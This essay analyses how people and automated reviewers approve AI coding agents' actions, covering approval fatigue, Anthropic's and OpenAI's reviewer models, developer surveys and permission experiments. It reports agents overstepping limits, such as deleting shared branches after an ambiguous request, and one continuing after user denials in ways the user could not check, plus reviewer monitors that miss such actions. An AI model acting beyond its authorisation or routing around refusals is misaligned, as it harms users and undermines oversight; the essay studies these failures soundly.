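Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions can therefore increase because users are supervising well, or decrease because the agent has improved. The agent has also taken over some of the supervision. On very complex tasks, it pauses to ask the user a question more than twice as often as the user interrupts it.

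### What a 97 percent approval rate can hide

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most individual and small-team subscribers, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single action, which the company regards as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, a behavior usually called *approval fatigue*. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

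The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. Then 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and each user below refuses 3,000 requests in total.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Requests approved | Dangerous actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful user | 90 of 100 | 2,910 | 97% | 10 |
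| An inattentive user | 14 of 100 | 2,986 | 97% | 86 |
| A user who refuses at random | 3 of 100 | 2,997 | 97% | 97 |

The careful user isn't necessarily wrong to refuse so many harmless requests, since a harmless command can still waste time or be part of a bad approach.

The approval rate alone would be evidence of a problem only if dangerous requests were common. If 5 percent of requests were dangerous, 100,000 requests would include 5,000 dangerous ones, and a user who refused only 3,000 requests would approve at least 2,000 of those. Nobody has published the actual share of dangerous requests, but Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands.

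The figure for rejected plans needs the same caution, because a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to danger, and users often reject one just to ask for changes. The 39 percent shows that people will push back when they have something they can judge, but not that they review plans more accurately. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before any work has begun, so the user can compare it with what he or she wanted, whereas a request to run one command arrives in the middle of other work, perhaps after dozens of similar requests that day.

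But approving a plan can't entirely replace reviewing actions, because the plan may leave out an important detail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that repeated the user's phrase would have looked fine, because it wouldn't have specified which copies the agent would delete.

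### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Only a test with known dangers can distinguish careful users from inattentive ones. For its August announcement, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

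Just 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to its automated reviewer, a second AI model, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published counts are enough to fill in how the two overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

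The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software reviewer missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. They did better on the commands that the reviewer caught, refusing 15 percent of them.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the best evidence of approval fatigue so far, but testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the beginning, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. The reviewer's performance did not change with session length. In the life-support simulator, people also looked at fewer readings over time, but they mostly skipped ones they didn't need.

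There are several reasons not to take 13.6 percent as the rate at which programmers catch dangerous commands at work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. They also knew less than a project's owner would about what a command would destroy. The announcement doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so the earlier accuracy formula can't be applied to them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default, and used its own standard for which commands were dangerous.

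None of this eliminates the gap of 75 percentage points. Even if people at work caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the reviewer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), an experienced outside developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent and wants more independent confirmation.

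Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer.

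This comparison is much weaker, because users chose the arrangement themselves. Someone working on a live database might well choose to approve every action, and manual approval would then look dangerous because cautious people chose it for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. The published percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, making manual approval slightly safer overall. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

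### Handing the approval to a second model

Many users had stopped approving actions well before Anthropic changed the default. By the company's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

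In Claude Code, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic explains that reading changes nothing and that the user can undo the edits. A second model reviews every other action. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of it. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons at more length and can reverse that decision.

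The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the quick judgment alone blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and both steps together blocked 0.4 percent. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Anthropic measured that share on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

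In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger, such as overwriting shared work, but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Authorisation is difficult for a person to judge too, though users at least know what they meant. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression". Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of them. In August the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

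OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, introduced a similar reviewer in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can work without permission. Under manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore had 3 decisions to make instead of 720.

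The reviewer approved 99 percent of the requests it considered, more than the 97 percent that Anthropic takes as a sign of careless clicking. The requests weren't the same, but the comparison shows again that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well requests are reviewed. In the invented example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, a reviewer that blocked 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones would stop 89 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. It would still approve 99.5 percent of all requests.

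The OpenAI figures don't show whether the 7 denials were correct, or whether any of the 713 approvals should have been denials. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox, so not all of the 10,000 actions were reviewed.

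The share of blocked actions also depends on what reaches the reviewer. Cursor, a coding tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it considers, and that about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption. This could mean that Cursor's reviewer is stricter than OpenAI's, or only that more of the routine requests never reach it.

When a user denies a request, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests while an agent was looking for a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. The researchers suggest letting users say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach. A programmer who won't let an agent open a password file may be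 happy for it to finish without the passwords, or may want it to abandon the attempt, but can't indicate which with a "deny" button.

### What developers say about their own checking

Independent evidence on how developers use these approvals comes mostly from surveys. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

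Approving some actions without a close look is reasonable. Access to the internet and other outside services was examined least, with 36 percent saying they often approved it without close review. But 21 percent said the same about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files.

The survey also gives mixed evidence on the idea that experienced users replace approval with closer watching. Developers who gave their agents more freedom approved more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Only a fifth of the whole sample kept or examined a log of the agent's actions, but 57 percent said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary. People may well be monitoring actively, as Anthropic suggests, but they seem to be checking mainly whether the agent is doing the right job.

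Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents. Hearing about such problems seems unlikely to make people careless, so the developers who knew of them may differ in some other way, such as working under more pressure.

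Salerno and colleagues followed 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permission. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all much alike and "after that, I stopped caring". People also said they paid more attention to riskier requests, with 77 percent looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

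Both surveys relied on volunteers' own accounts, and people probably described their behavior too favorably. Still, developers with real projects reported clicking through as Anthropic's testers did, though less often. This suggests that the testers didn't click through only because nothing was at stake.

Some researchers have proposed agents that learn from a user's past approvals which actions to stop asking about. Salerno and colleagues conclude, rightly it seems, that if the user gave many of those approvals because they were tired or facing a deadline, the agent would learn to do things the user never really agreed to.

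### Reviewing the larger choices

If people review plans more willingly than commands, companies could have them focus on the larger choices and leave the commands to software. Companies may have little alternative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

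But people can also defer on large choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, such as how to interpret ambiguous evidence, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent favoured. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts did not know it had been chosen at random.

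The analysts went with the agent's choice 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, which made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose a method if the agent favoured it. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations.

Both answers were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view might reasonably accept a well-argued suggestion from the agent. It is worrying, though, that the analysts reported so little of the agent's influence. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), so this is again a company studying its own product, though this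 time the result is not flattering.

This seems to conflict with users rejecting 39 percent of plans, but the difference may be that programmers usually know what the program should do and can see when a plan would produce something else. An analyst choosing between two sound methods has no such standard, and the only detailed argument comes from the agent. If so, reviewing plans works well for keeping the agent on task but does little to ensure that anyone has thought independently about the method.

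### Automatic approval outside programming

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps, again for individual and small-team subscribers. Many people use these apps for email, documents and other everyday work. The company notes in its August announcement that the data there are specifically about Claude Code.

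An independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to the new setting. It had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 excessive ones. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

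| | Approved every action | Model passed on the doubtful ones | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who approved every action blocked far more than the coding testers did, though the two tasks were very different. Yan's requests numbered only 18 and described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Actions that went too far were also common, and a person might want some of them. In the first group, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling. So some people who failed to block an action were probably accepting an offer of help.

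The second group's result suggests a risk in passing only the doubtful cases to people. Seven of the ten requests they received were excessive, compared with seven of eighteen in the first group, so any request should have made them more cautious. But they approved slightly more of the excessive actions than the first group did. Nobody had told them how the model chose when to ask, and a message explaining why it had stopped might have helped.

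Writing rules did not protect people either, mainly because they avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable. All three groups felt about equally in control.

Unlike Yan's second arrangement, Anthropic's reviewer blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another route before involving the user. It is unclear whether this suits everyday work. The standard for code is fairly clear, because almost nobody wants an agent to wipe a live database. It is harder for software to predict whether someone would mind it reading their bank transactions to plan a holiday budget, which about a third of people in Yan's first group allowed.

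Outside researchers can't yet answer the question with data from real use, because the records belong to the companies. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw only totals and categories, and none of them studied whether people's approvals were well judged. A company about to change a default could help by introducing the change to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, as eBay did with its dashboard. It could then compare the harm across all their sessions, including those its safety systems never flagged.
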